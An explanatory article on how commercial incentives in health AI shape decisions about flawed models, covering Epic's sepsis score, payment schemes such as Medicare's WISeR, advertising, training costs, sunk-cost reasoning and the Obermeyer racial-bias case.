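# Commercial incentives in health AI: training costs, flawed models and targeted advertising

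## How health AI companies use data and earn money

Health AI is software that uses machine learning to inform decisions about health. It includes risk scores built into hospital record systems, programs that analyze scans, and chatbots that answer the public's medical questions. Private companies build much of it, and they need revenue to pay for data, training, staff and computers. What earns them revenue often helps patients, but not always. Critics worry in particular that a company may keep selling and adjusting a model after serious problems have surfaced, or may use health data or health conversations to sell advertising. Most of the evidence on both concerns comes from the United States.

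Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays in their hospital. According to a summary by the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of those stays involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, while raising alerts on 18% of all stays.

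A company that learns its model is flawed can repair it, limit its use or take it off the market, but it still has to pay its staff in the meantime. Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, on Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revision, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. It is unclear from these figures why some organisations still used the original, since hospitals also decide when to switch, and changing a live alert system takes work.

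### Where health data enters a model's life

Health AI models are usually trained on records that hospitals made for other reasons. Clinicians write notes to treat patients, so the notes contain personal abbreviations and gaps, and insurers' claims record what somebody billed. Companies can also use data from outside medicine. *Value-creation in the health data domain* (Fiske, Degelsegger-Márquez and colleagues, 2022) separates three layers of data: data from medical settings, such as lab tests; data from elsewhere that is relevant to a health question, such as an activity tracker's step count; and data with no apparent link to health, such as card purchases, which a company can combine with other sources to infer a condition.

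The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle health information for them. It does not apply to most consumer apps, so it covers a blood pressure reading in a hospital record but usually not the same reading typed into a wellness app.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit known outcomes in past records. This costs very little for a simple risk score and a great deal for a language model. Someone has to choose what counts as the outcome. Epic used billing codes to define sepsis for its original sepsis model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called this definition "imprecise". The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order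 antibiotics generally suspect an infection, so part of the score reflected what staff had already noticed.

Fine-tuning means further training on a narrower set of data. Each hospital can fine-tune Epic's revised model on data from its own past patients, and all four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues did so before switching it on. Before or after release, researchers can carry out external validation, which tests the model on patients and sites not used to build it. Once in use, the model needs live data, since Epic's software recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes. The score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so an alert threshold that works in one place can fail elsewhere. Retraining the model or setting a new threshold later requires fresh patient data.

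### Accuracy and clinical benefit

Developers usually judge a risk score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Epic's revised model had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 across the four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But even a model that ranks patients well can produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare.

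In the Michigan data, sepsis occurred in 4.1% of the stays counted. At the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the model also flagged 17% of patients without sepsis. In 1,000 stays, it would therefore flag about 25 of the 41 with sepsis and about 163 of the 959 without it, so about 13% of its flags would be correct. The calculation omits 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, those in which the patient met the criteria within the first hour and before a blood count came back, because Epic advises against using scores from that period.

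A correct alert helps a patient only if it leads a clinician to act sooner and the earlier treatment works. Clinical benefit is an improvement in outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival, function or quality of life. Wong and colleagues measured predictive accuracy. A study of clinical benefit would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the alerts.

This gap is central to *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026). They point out that AUROC summarises performance over all patients, so it does not represent what any individual gains or loses. Developers prefer outcomes that are quick to collect in bulk, such as cholesterol levels, over strokes, amputations or lost vision, which take years of follow-up and fit badly into a software development cycle. This preference is older than AI, and Khan and colleagues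 cite a review of diabetes trials in which only 18% had a patient-important outcome as their main measure. They want randomised trials, comparison with patients' outcomes in routine care, and a say for patients and doctors in what a model should achieve.

Khan and colleagues put part of the blame on private funders, who seek short-term returns. They argue from principle and the history of medicine, and do not count how often AI companies have put revenue first. Commerce cannot be the whole explanation, because academic computer scientists also rely on AUROC. But it gives companies a further reason to stop at AUROC, since a trial costs money, delays sales and may produce unfavorable results.

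### Who pays, and what the payment rewards

Hospitals mostly buy health AI by licence. *Economic Factors Associated with AI Adoption in Oncology*, a study of Romanian cancer care, lists the recurring charges: an annual subscription, fees per scan, revalidation, and monitoring for drift (the loss of accuracy as patients and practice change). Under a licence, vendors earn money by getting hospitals to install their tools and keep using them. This incentive aligns with clinical benefit when the hospital tests the tool on its own patients and is ready to cancel if it doesn't help them.

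A useful tool can fail commercially if hospitals earn nothing extra by using it. Romania's public insurer pays hospitals a set tariff per inpatient case, so software that finds more tumours brings in no extra money and has to be funded from the same budget as staff. American hospitals also generally absorb the cost of AI-assisted colonoscopy, according to *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, which considers wide adoption unlikely without reimbursement, however well the technology performs. Paying a fee for each use would help the vendor, but *Valuing diagnostic AI* repeats a warning that such fees could encourage overuse, and proposes a price that reflects the clinical value a tool adds. Bundled payments, in which an insurer pays one sum for a whole episode of care, come closer to rewarding outcomes. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* argues that software that prevents complications or readmissions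 pays for itself under this arrangement. However, a fixed sum can also reward a hospital for providing too little care.

Insurers can instead pay a company out of the money it saves them. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurer for older and some disabled people, began a six-state trial called WISeR, in which private companies use AI to review requests for procedures prone to overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. According to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, if the company turns down a request in advance, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, bases the payment on average regional spending on that service. If the company turns down a claim after treatment, CMS bases the payment on what Medicare would have paid. In both cases it then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for accuracy and speed. The company earns nothing for an approval. The trial has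 substantial safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, the company receives only one payment per patient for a given service, and CMS withholds or recovers the money if an appeal succeeds.

This payment is consistent with the patient's interest when the refused care is useless. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study of the first six months by Neprash and Barnett, which found that steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20% relative to other states, with no significant change in services outside the scheme. But the researchers counted procedures and did not measure pain or mobility, and Levin-Scherz accepts that some patients might have benefited from the care. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) reports concern that the formula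 gives companies a reason to maximise denials. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors within months of launch over backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denial. The letters suggest that the safeguards needed active enforcement, but they do not prove that the pay formula caused the denials.

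German insurers pay for apps that doctors prescribe. The scheme requires a medical benefit attributable to the app itself, so on paper it comes closest of these arrangements to paying for clinical benefit. *The future digital outpatient clinic for movement disorders* (Koeglsperger, Höllerhage et al., 2026) counts more than 60 listed apps but finds that the evidence for many of them is still immature and relies heavily on patients' own reports.

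When users pay by subscription, the company earns from renewals. This works well for benefits users can feel, such as better sleep, but poorly for a lower risk of stroke ten years later. Comfort may matter more than either kind of benefit. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite a study of three wearable devices in which the share of patients willing to continue after a week's trial ranged from 14% to 87% by device.

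OpenEvidence, an American company whose search tool answers doctors' clinical questions from the medical literature, announced in January 2026 that it had passed $100 million in annual revenue while remaining free to doctors. It supported about 18 million consultations in December 2025, up from 3 million a month a year earlier. eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* reports that drug and device makers pay for short video adverts that appear according to what the doctor is searching for. Advertising based only on the current search is called contextual advertising. Targeted advertising uses data about the person, which health websites may pass on through tracking pixels, small pieces of code that report a visitor's actions to an outside company. With both kinds, income rises with use and with how much each user is worth to a sponsor. Free access helps clinics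 that could not afford a subscription. The incentive also partly favours quality, because good answers bring doctors back, but it can work against quality when a sponsor would gain from a different answer.

Drug companies also want data to find trial participants or to build comparison groups from routine records. Fiske and colleagues discuss PatientsLikeMe, a company that lets patients share their symptoms and treatments with each other and offers the same data to medical researchers. Its income depends on many patients contributing detailed entries. If the research leads to better treatment, the benefit may come years later and go to people other than the contributors.

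### What makes a conflict of interest

All of these arrangements give a company interests besides the patient's, but that alone does not create a conflict of interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's decisions or actions regarding a primary one. In medicine, the primary interest is usually the patient's welfare, while the secondary interest may be money, promotion or a favour to a friend. A conflict exists whenever circumstances create this risk, even if the secondary interest never influences anyone.

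A conflict of interest may cause bias, a consistent lean in judgement that is usually unintentional. According to Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, people who profit from recommending a course of action recommend it more often while honestly believing they are objective. Fraud, by contrast, requires an intention to deceive. Ordinary profit-seeking differs from both. The National Academies treat financial interests as legitimate, even desirable, so long as they do not outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

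Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, add practical tests for identifying a conflict of interest. Other people must rely on the decision, one interest must have an ethical claim to come first, and the conflict must be removable in principle and push in a predictable direction. A vendor advising hospitals on whether its own model is still safe fits these tests well. Hospitals depend on its knowledge of a proprietary product, patient safety comes first, and the vendor earns revenue from continued use. Handing the assessment to outsiders would remove much of the conflict. Bero and Grundy also report that research paid for by drug, tobacco, food and chemical companies tends to favour the sponsor's product, even after allowing for other flaws in method. Software research is probably subject to the same bias, but those studies did not measure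 health AI.

The definition fits doctors better than companies. Doctors accept a professional duty to put patients first, but a company's directors answer to shareholders, for whom profit is not a secondary interest. *More Patients or Healthier Populations?* extends the idea to institutions whose incentives conflict with a public mission, which describes a hospital or a ministry better than a software firm. It seems more useful to apply the term to particular judgements that ought to serve the patient, such as which alert threshold to recommend or when to warn customers about a fault.

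### The case for commercial development

Turning a promising model into a dependable product takes trials, regulatory approval and years of upkeep, which public funders rarely cover. Koeglsperger and colleagues, mostly academic neurologists, call commercial incentives "legitimate and necessary" for that reason. Khan and colleagues report that in Canada in 2024, private industry put 26.4 billion Canadian dollars into natural science and engineering research, compared with 11.3 billion from federal and provincial governments. All but 1.3 billion of industry's money stayed within industry. In American health research, private money has gone more towards commercial applications, and public money more towards basic knowledge and long-term effects on patients. Public money does sometimes support the use of AI products. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* notes that a British public award has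 helped to fund the National Health Service's purchases of AI. But research grants end, while a model in daily use still needs maintenance. Epic, a company with paying customers and a reason to keep them, produced a second sepsis model that outperformed its first at every site Wong and colleagues tested.

Commercial funding reduces openness because companies guard their algorithms as property, which makes it hard for outsiders to check them. Khan and colleagues nonetheless expect profit and patient benefit to converge over time, as trusted products win business from untrustworthy ones. That depends on buyers being able to tell which products are trustworthy. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's original model by the time outside tests revealed its weakness. Wong and colleagues observe that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them on their own patients.

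## How training costs affect the decision to stop or continue

When outside tests show that a health model is flawed, its vendor has to decide whether to keep selling it. That decision depends less on what the vendor spent on training than on whether it can avoid most of the cost of the harm. One explanation for why vendors continue is that training is expensive and they have to earn the money back. On this account, they keep selling because stopping would forfeit revenue, even when stopping would be better for patients. Each step is partly true, but the conclusion follows only if the vendor also avoids most of the cost of the harm.

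### How expensive training is

Most of the Claude language models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for this efficiency.

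Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run by calculating the chip-hours it needs and multiplying by the hourly rent. They assume a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, of which initial training uses between 15% and 35%, and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take between 80 million and 187 million chip-hours and cost between about $120 million and $560 million. This is only a rough guide to Anthropic's costs, because Denain and Wu chose the values for two Chinese companies and because reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, uses chips less efficiently.

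The final training run is a small part of what developers spend on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that it accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released.

Total spending on computing is much larger and growing quickly. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Much of this money pays for answering users' requests. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion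 on training and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, against revenue of $4.5 billion.

Developers of simpler health AI, such as sepsis scores, spend mostly on things other than training. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) lists computing, data and large sales teams as the main costs for health AI developers. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to build a model that predicts sudden cardiac death from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. He told a US congressional committee that assembling the data took ten years (*Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, 2025). He estimates that clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, costs nearly $1 million. Like training costs, these are sunk costs once the company has paid them,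 meaning that no later decision can recover the money.

### Whether a company must earn the money back

A company can go for years without recovering what it spent, as long as investors keep funding it. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter, so it grew even though revenue rose by almost half. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. The two companies count revenue differently, and their losses also reflect salaries and the cost of running models, so these figures do not measure the cost of training.

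Investors expect a return eventually. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is hard to justify unless revenue keeps growing fast. The company has also looked for new sources of income, and began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

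Health care alone could not repay these sums. Jain and colleagues put total American spending on health information technology at about $46 billion. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone now spends on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Developers of general models therefore depend mostly on other customers, and withdrawing one health product would hardly affect whether they recover their training costs. It would matter much more to a company whose only product is a health model.

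Competition can also push companies to sell a model even when it wasn't expensive to train. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which gives guidance on large models that handle text, images and other data, describes companies rushing these models to market before fully understanding how they work. Being first can win a lasting share of the market. WHO quotes one executive who thought it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. WHO calls the result "ethical debt", because companies put off dealing with risks and vulnerable people eventually suffer the consequences.

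Stopping sales loses revenue, but the amount depends on the contract and on what customers do next. A vendor that charges per use loses income as soon as its product goes offline, while one that sells annual licences may lose little from a short pause. Some customers return after a repair, and others may switch to another product from the same vendor. The vendor also saves the cost of running the model while it is offline.

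### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a company has spent $80 million training a model and then discovers that it is flawed. If the company keeps selling the model while repairing it, it earns $30 million in revenue and pays $10 million for the repair. Selling during the repair also causes $40 million of harm to patients, of which the company pays only $5 million in compensation. If the company withdraws the model and relaunches it after the repair, the repair still costs $10 million, but lost sales reduce revenue to $15 million. If it stops for good, it earns and spends nothing more.

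| Option | Revenue | Repair cost | Compensation paid | Company's gain | Harm the company does not pay for | Gain after counting all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell while repairing | $30m | $10m | $5m | $15m | $35m | −$20m |
| Withdraw, repair, relaunch | $15m | $10m | $0 | $5m | $0 | $5m |
| Stop for good | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The company earns most by selling the model while repairing it, but withdrawing and repairing it is best when all the harm is counted. The table omits the $80 million training cost. Subtracting it from every option would leave the company with a loss of $65 million, $75 million or $80 million, and selling while repairing would still be its best option. The ranking would also be the same if training had cost $8 million or $800 million. The company's best option differs from the best option overall only because patients bear $35 million of harm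 without compensation.

For the company, continuing is worth $10 million more than withdrawing the model, so fairly small changes could reverse its decision. It would do better to withdraw the model if it had to pay for more than $15 million of the harm, if revenue from the flawed model fell below $20 million, or if keeping it on sale cost the company more than $10 million in lost sales of other products.

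Continuing to sell the model during the repair can also be the right choice. If the total harm were below $15 million, this would produce the largest overall gain, although injured patients would still lose while the company profited. The harm must also be counted net of the model's benefits. A sepsis model that misses many cases may still catch some that staff would have overlooked, and withdrawing it would lose that benefit.

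### How past spending can still matter

The $80 million can affect the decision if the company borrowed it. Suppose the company has to repay $12 million this year and has no other money. Withdrawing the model would bring in $5 million, and the company would default. Continuing to sell it would bring in $15 million, enough to make the repayment. A company close to bankruptcy also has less to lose from lawsuits, because injured patients generally cannot collect more than its assets and insurance cover. If shareholders had put up the whole $80 million, the company would have nothing to repay, so how a company financed its training can matter more than how much it spent.

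Long-term contracts for computing can have a similar effect. In *'We must pay Google the difference'*, a September report on Anthropic's prospectus for investors, Dina (2026) writes that the company has committed to $518 billion of computing that it largely cannot cancel. A month later, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic owes this money even if it withdraws a product. But it can use the same chips for something else, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand, so a single health feature is unlikely to determine whether it can pay.

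Shareholders can also exert pressure, even though the company doesn't have to repay them on a fixed date. A company's valuation depends on expected growth, so news that it is withdrawing a product could cost its owners much more than the product's revenue. This gives the company a reason to delay bad news when it is raising money or preparing to list its shares. However, concealing a serious fault from investors creates legal risks.

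Training costs also matter when the company would have to pay them again. A patch, such as a new alert threshold or a filter on a chatbot's answers, is usually cheap, but sometimes only retraining would remove the flaw. If retraining cost another $80 million, withdrawing and retraining the model in the example would lose the company $65 million, so it would prefer to patch the model or stop for good. It makes sense for the company to weigh this cost, since it has not yet spent the money. But patients may be left with a patch that reduces the effects of the flaw without removing it.

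Retraining will often cost less than the original project because the developers already know which experiments worked. Final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research computing costs at each company that Denain and Wu examined. Better algorithms may reduce the cost further. The savings are smaller when the data caused the problem. If a model learned from a poor definition of a disease, such as the billing codes behind Epic's first sepsis model, developers may need newly labelled records as well as another training run.

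### Escalation of commitment

People sometimes put more into a failing project because of what they have already put in. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Barry Staw tested for it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by asking 240 business students to play an executive who splits research money between two divisions of a company. Half chose which division should receive an initial $10 million, while the other half read that someone else had chosen. The students then learned how the chosen division had performed and split a further $20 million between the two.

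Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the chosen division roughly $8 million to $9 million. One of those other groups read the same bad results but had not made the first choice, so personal responsibility, rather than the division's need for money, seems to explain much of the difference.

In their 1985 paper *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested how money already spent affects the decision to continue a project. They asked 48 people to imagine running a company that had spent 90% of its $10 million budget for building a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. Of the 48, 41 would have spent the remaining 10%. They asked another 60 people whether they would spend $1 million on the same inferior plane, without mentioning any earlier spending, and 10 said yes.

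Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment at a university theatre, where they randomly gave some buyers of $15 season tickets a discount of $2 or $7. Buyers who paid full price attended an average of 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. The difference disappeared in the second half, which suggests that the influence of a sunk cost can fade.

A company has a board, accountants and investors who might correct such mistakes. *In Too Deep*, a 2025 paper by Marius Guenzel, looks for the effect in corporate acquisitions where the buyer agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose before the deal closed, those shares became more valuable, so the acquisition cost more for reasons that had little to do with the business. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these cost changes lowered by 8% to 9% the rate at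 which buyers later sold off the business. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who made the acquisition was still in office.

Guenzel's study is the closest match to a company's decision about a flawed model, because it examined real decisions involving large sums. However, the effect is modest, and keeping a disappointing business does not usually injure customers. Staw's and Guenzel's results suggest the inexpensive precaution of letting someone who did not approve the original project decide whether to withdraw the model. These studies did not include health AI companies, so it is unclear how often escalation affects them.

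### Smaller health companies

Many small health companies pay for access to another company's large model instead of training their own, and adapt it with instructions, medical documents or fine-tuning. Their bill for the model typically rises with use and falls when they stop using it, so they have sunk much less money into training than the model's developer.

Start-ups may face more pressure in other respects. A start-up with one product loses all its revenue by withdrawing it, and may have only a few months' cash and investors to satisfy. Jain and colleagues argue that American hospitals spend so much of their technology budgets on record systems, equipment, security and salaries that too little is left to support the returns investors assumed when they funded AI tools. They cite a study of insurance claims which found that only two of more than 500 FDA-cleared AI devices had over 10,000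 paid claims in four years. Companies that earn so little from each product cannot easily give up a customer.

If the flaw comes from the underlying model, a small company also usually cannot retrain the model to fix it. The company can add safeguards or change supplier, so its options depend on how many suppliers there are. WHO warns that rising training costs could lead to "industrial capture", in which a few companies control a component that many health products need and crowd out universities, start-ups and even governments. WHO cites research showing that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Industry spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion.

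High training costs could make it harder to stop using a flawed model, regardless of what its developer prefers. WHO is concerned that health systems may come to rely on models that developers fail to maintain, or update only for rich countries. If a hospital has no alternative, its threat to cancel has little force, and withdrawing the model could disrupt care even when doing so is justified.

More recent spending figures make the warning somewhat less worrying. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai both released their own models. Companies behind the leaders can learn from published work or train on a leading model's outputs, which may save them money, although Denain and Wu consider the evidence for such savings inconclusive. Most hospitals and universities cannot afford even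 the smaller sums.

### What pushes a company to stop

Liability makes a vendor pay for more of the harm it causes, but how much it pays depends partly on whether courts hold the developer, the hospital or the doctor responsible. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups held in 2025 with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center, including clinicians, developers and patient advocates. Some participants wanted developers, health systems and doctors to share responsibility for errors, while others thought doctors should bear more of it because they make the final decision. If the law follows the second view, vendors will have less reason to withdraw a flawed product.

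A poor product can also damage sales of a company's other products. Participants told Ulizio and colleagues that disappointment with Epic's sepsis model had made clinicians at one hospital hesitant to adopt the company's other models. One doctor thought the alerts had "lost everyone's trust". These are the views of a few people at one medical centre, and clinicians' hesitation may not lead a hospital to cancel a contract. But for a vendor that sells hospitals many products, lost trust could easily cost more than one alert earns. A start-up with a single product doesn't face this risk to other sales.

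Buyers can add to this pressure by testing models themselves. Jain and colleagues recommend that hospitals estimate a tool's benefit before adopting it and check afterwards whether it appeared. Many hospitals lack the staff for this, so Jain and colleagues propose a national network of testing laboratories and, later, shared software that hospitals can run themselves. A vendor that expects such checks has less to gain from keeping a flawed model on sale, because customers will find the problem and may stop paying.

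A hospital's spending on AI can discourage it from testing the models. A developer in one of the Texas focus groups described a "vicious cycle" in which hospitals see more patients to pay for AI and then need still more efficiency to cope. The developer worried that checking the models could "fall to the side", but the focus groups did not measure how often hospitals skip validation for this reason. The comment suggests that money already spent on AI could bias hospitals as well as developers.

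### Paying for measured benefit

Insurers could narrow the gap between profit and patient welfare by paying more for models that help patients. Jain and colleagues argue that the lack of suitable payment for AI has led the industry to favour tools with financial benefits over those with clinical ones. Charging by use rewards volume, so they also consider performance-based pricing, which ties payment to a measured result. For example, the vendor of a tool that detects worsening heart failure could receive a basic fee plus a share of what a hospital saves through fewer readmissions.

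When vendors are paid by results, it is difficult to choose which result to pay for. Jain and colleagues warn that a vendor who earns a share of extra billing has a reason to make patients look sicker on paper, and that one who earns a share of savings may help insurers deny care. Their article is a perspective based on other researchers' work, and one of its two lead authors works for a venture capital firm. The examples show how payment by results can go wrong, but not how often.

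Obermeyer wants Medicare to create payment codes for AI tools that meet specific quality and cost goals. The codes would be open to any vendor, and the price would depend on the value a tool creates. Obermeyer argues that companies underinvest in clinical AI because they do not know what insurers will pay. For example, implanted heart defibrillators cost up to $50,000 per patient and two-thirds never fire, while hundreds of thousands of Americans without one die suddenly each year. A model that identified the right patients could save lives and money, and a payment code would give its developer a predictable way to earn back the cost of building it. Obermeyer has a stake in this market as a co-founder of Dandelion Health, a health data company that is working with the American Heart Association on evaluating AI tools.

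This kind of payment could change the company's decision in the worked example. If the flaw reduced the model's measured benefit enough to push revenue below $20 million, the company would earn more by withdrawing and repairing the model. But Medicare would have to keep measuring benefit after launch. Obermeyer suggests that one possible standard for payment is a required level of predictive performance, while accepting that only a randomised trial can show how a tool affects patients' health. If Medicare checked accuracy once and then paid a fixed price per use, the company would still earn its $30 million from the flawed model.

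## When a flawed model should be repaired, restricted or withdrawn

Withdrawing a flawed model can deprive patients of a useful tool, so a company isn't necessarily wrong to keep refining it. The best response depends largely on what happens to patients while the company repairs the model.

### Four responses

A company can repair a model while hospitals go on using it, or take it out of use until it is repaired. It can also restrict the product by keeping it on sale but removing some uses, users or features. For example, a company might switch off a score for children if it trained the model only on adults. Or it can withdraw the product permanently. A company can combine these responses, for instance by restricting a model today and releasing a repaired version next month. Hospitals can switch off or restrict most tools themselves, but they usually can't retrain a vendor's model.

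### How to choose between them

Whether to repair, restrict or withdraw a flawed model depends first on how severe and frequent the harm is. A rare fault can still injure many people because the same software runs in many hospitals. A fault that harms one patient in 10,000 will harm about 100 if clinicians use the model on a million patients. Even when the average rate of harm is low, one group of patients may bear most of it.

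Errors do less damage when users can detect them. A doctor will probably notice if software lists a man as pregnant, but may not notice that a risk score is slightly too low. If developers know what causes an error, they can work out which patients it affects and whether a repair removes it. Otherwise they may fix only the reported cases.

A flawed model may still be better than the alternative, which could be an older version, a rival product, the unaided judgement of staff or no help at all. Developers can often test a repair before it affects care by running the new version on past records, or alongside the old one without showing staff the results. If neither is possible, the repair can only be tested by using it in the care of patients.

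The FDA weighs similar factors when a company recalls a medical device. Its *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* lists the seriousness and likelihood of the hazard, the people at greatest risk, how obvious the defect is to users, and whether essential products would remain available.

It is reasonable to keep a flawed model in use during repair when patients are better off with it than without it. The model should come out of use before repair if the harm is severe, users can't see the harm, and a safer alternative exists. Restriction works best when the harm is confined to particular uses or patients. Permanent withdrawal makes sense when nobody can find a repair that would make the model better than the alternative.

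### A badly set alert threshold

Setting a hospital's alert threshold for a risk score too high is more dangerous than setting it too low, because the error is harder to detect. Staff soon complain about the false alarms that a low threshold produces, but when the threshold is too high, patients who need help trigger no alert and staff may not realise that anything is wrong.

Repairing the model while it stays in use is usually the right response, because the cause is simple and only the threshold has to change. The hospital can apply several thresholds to last year's scores and count the cases each would have caught and the false alarms each would have produced. If missed cases could be fatal, the hospital can lower the threshold immediately and accept extra alarms while it completes the analysis.

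Past records can't show how staff will react to more alerts, so it helps to try the new threshold on one ward first. If every threshold either misses too many cases or raises too many false alarms, the model is at fault, and adjusting the threshold further only delays the decision to retrain or withdraw it.

### A model trained to predict the wrong thing

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used commercial score, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the outcome it was built to predict.

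The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of health need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty reaching care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. Since less spending produced a lower score, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get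 the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably not close the whole gap, because it has to predict illnesses, while the simulation used the ones patients turned out to have.

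The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, except that each predicted a different outcome. They tested the models on patients whose records were not in the training data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
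| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to an insurer or hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. But commercial motives can't fully explain the choice to predict spending, because non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar algorithms.

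Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on national data for 3,695,943 patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers took no payment and planned to work with the manufacturer on including the improvements in a future version. The test measured bias in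 the scores, not whether patients' health would improve.

This flaw was common and hard to detect, since a routine comparison of predicted and actual spending would not have revealed it. But once researchers had identified the cause, the manufacturer could test a repair on past records. Meanwhile, hospitals could have used their own records of chronic illness to choose among patients with similar scores. With that precaution and a firm deadline, it seems defensible to keep using the model while it is repaired.

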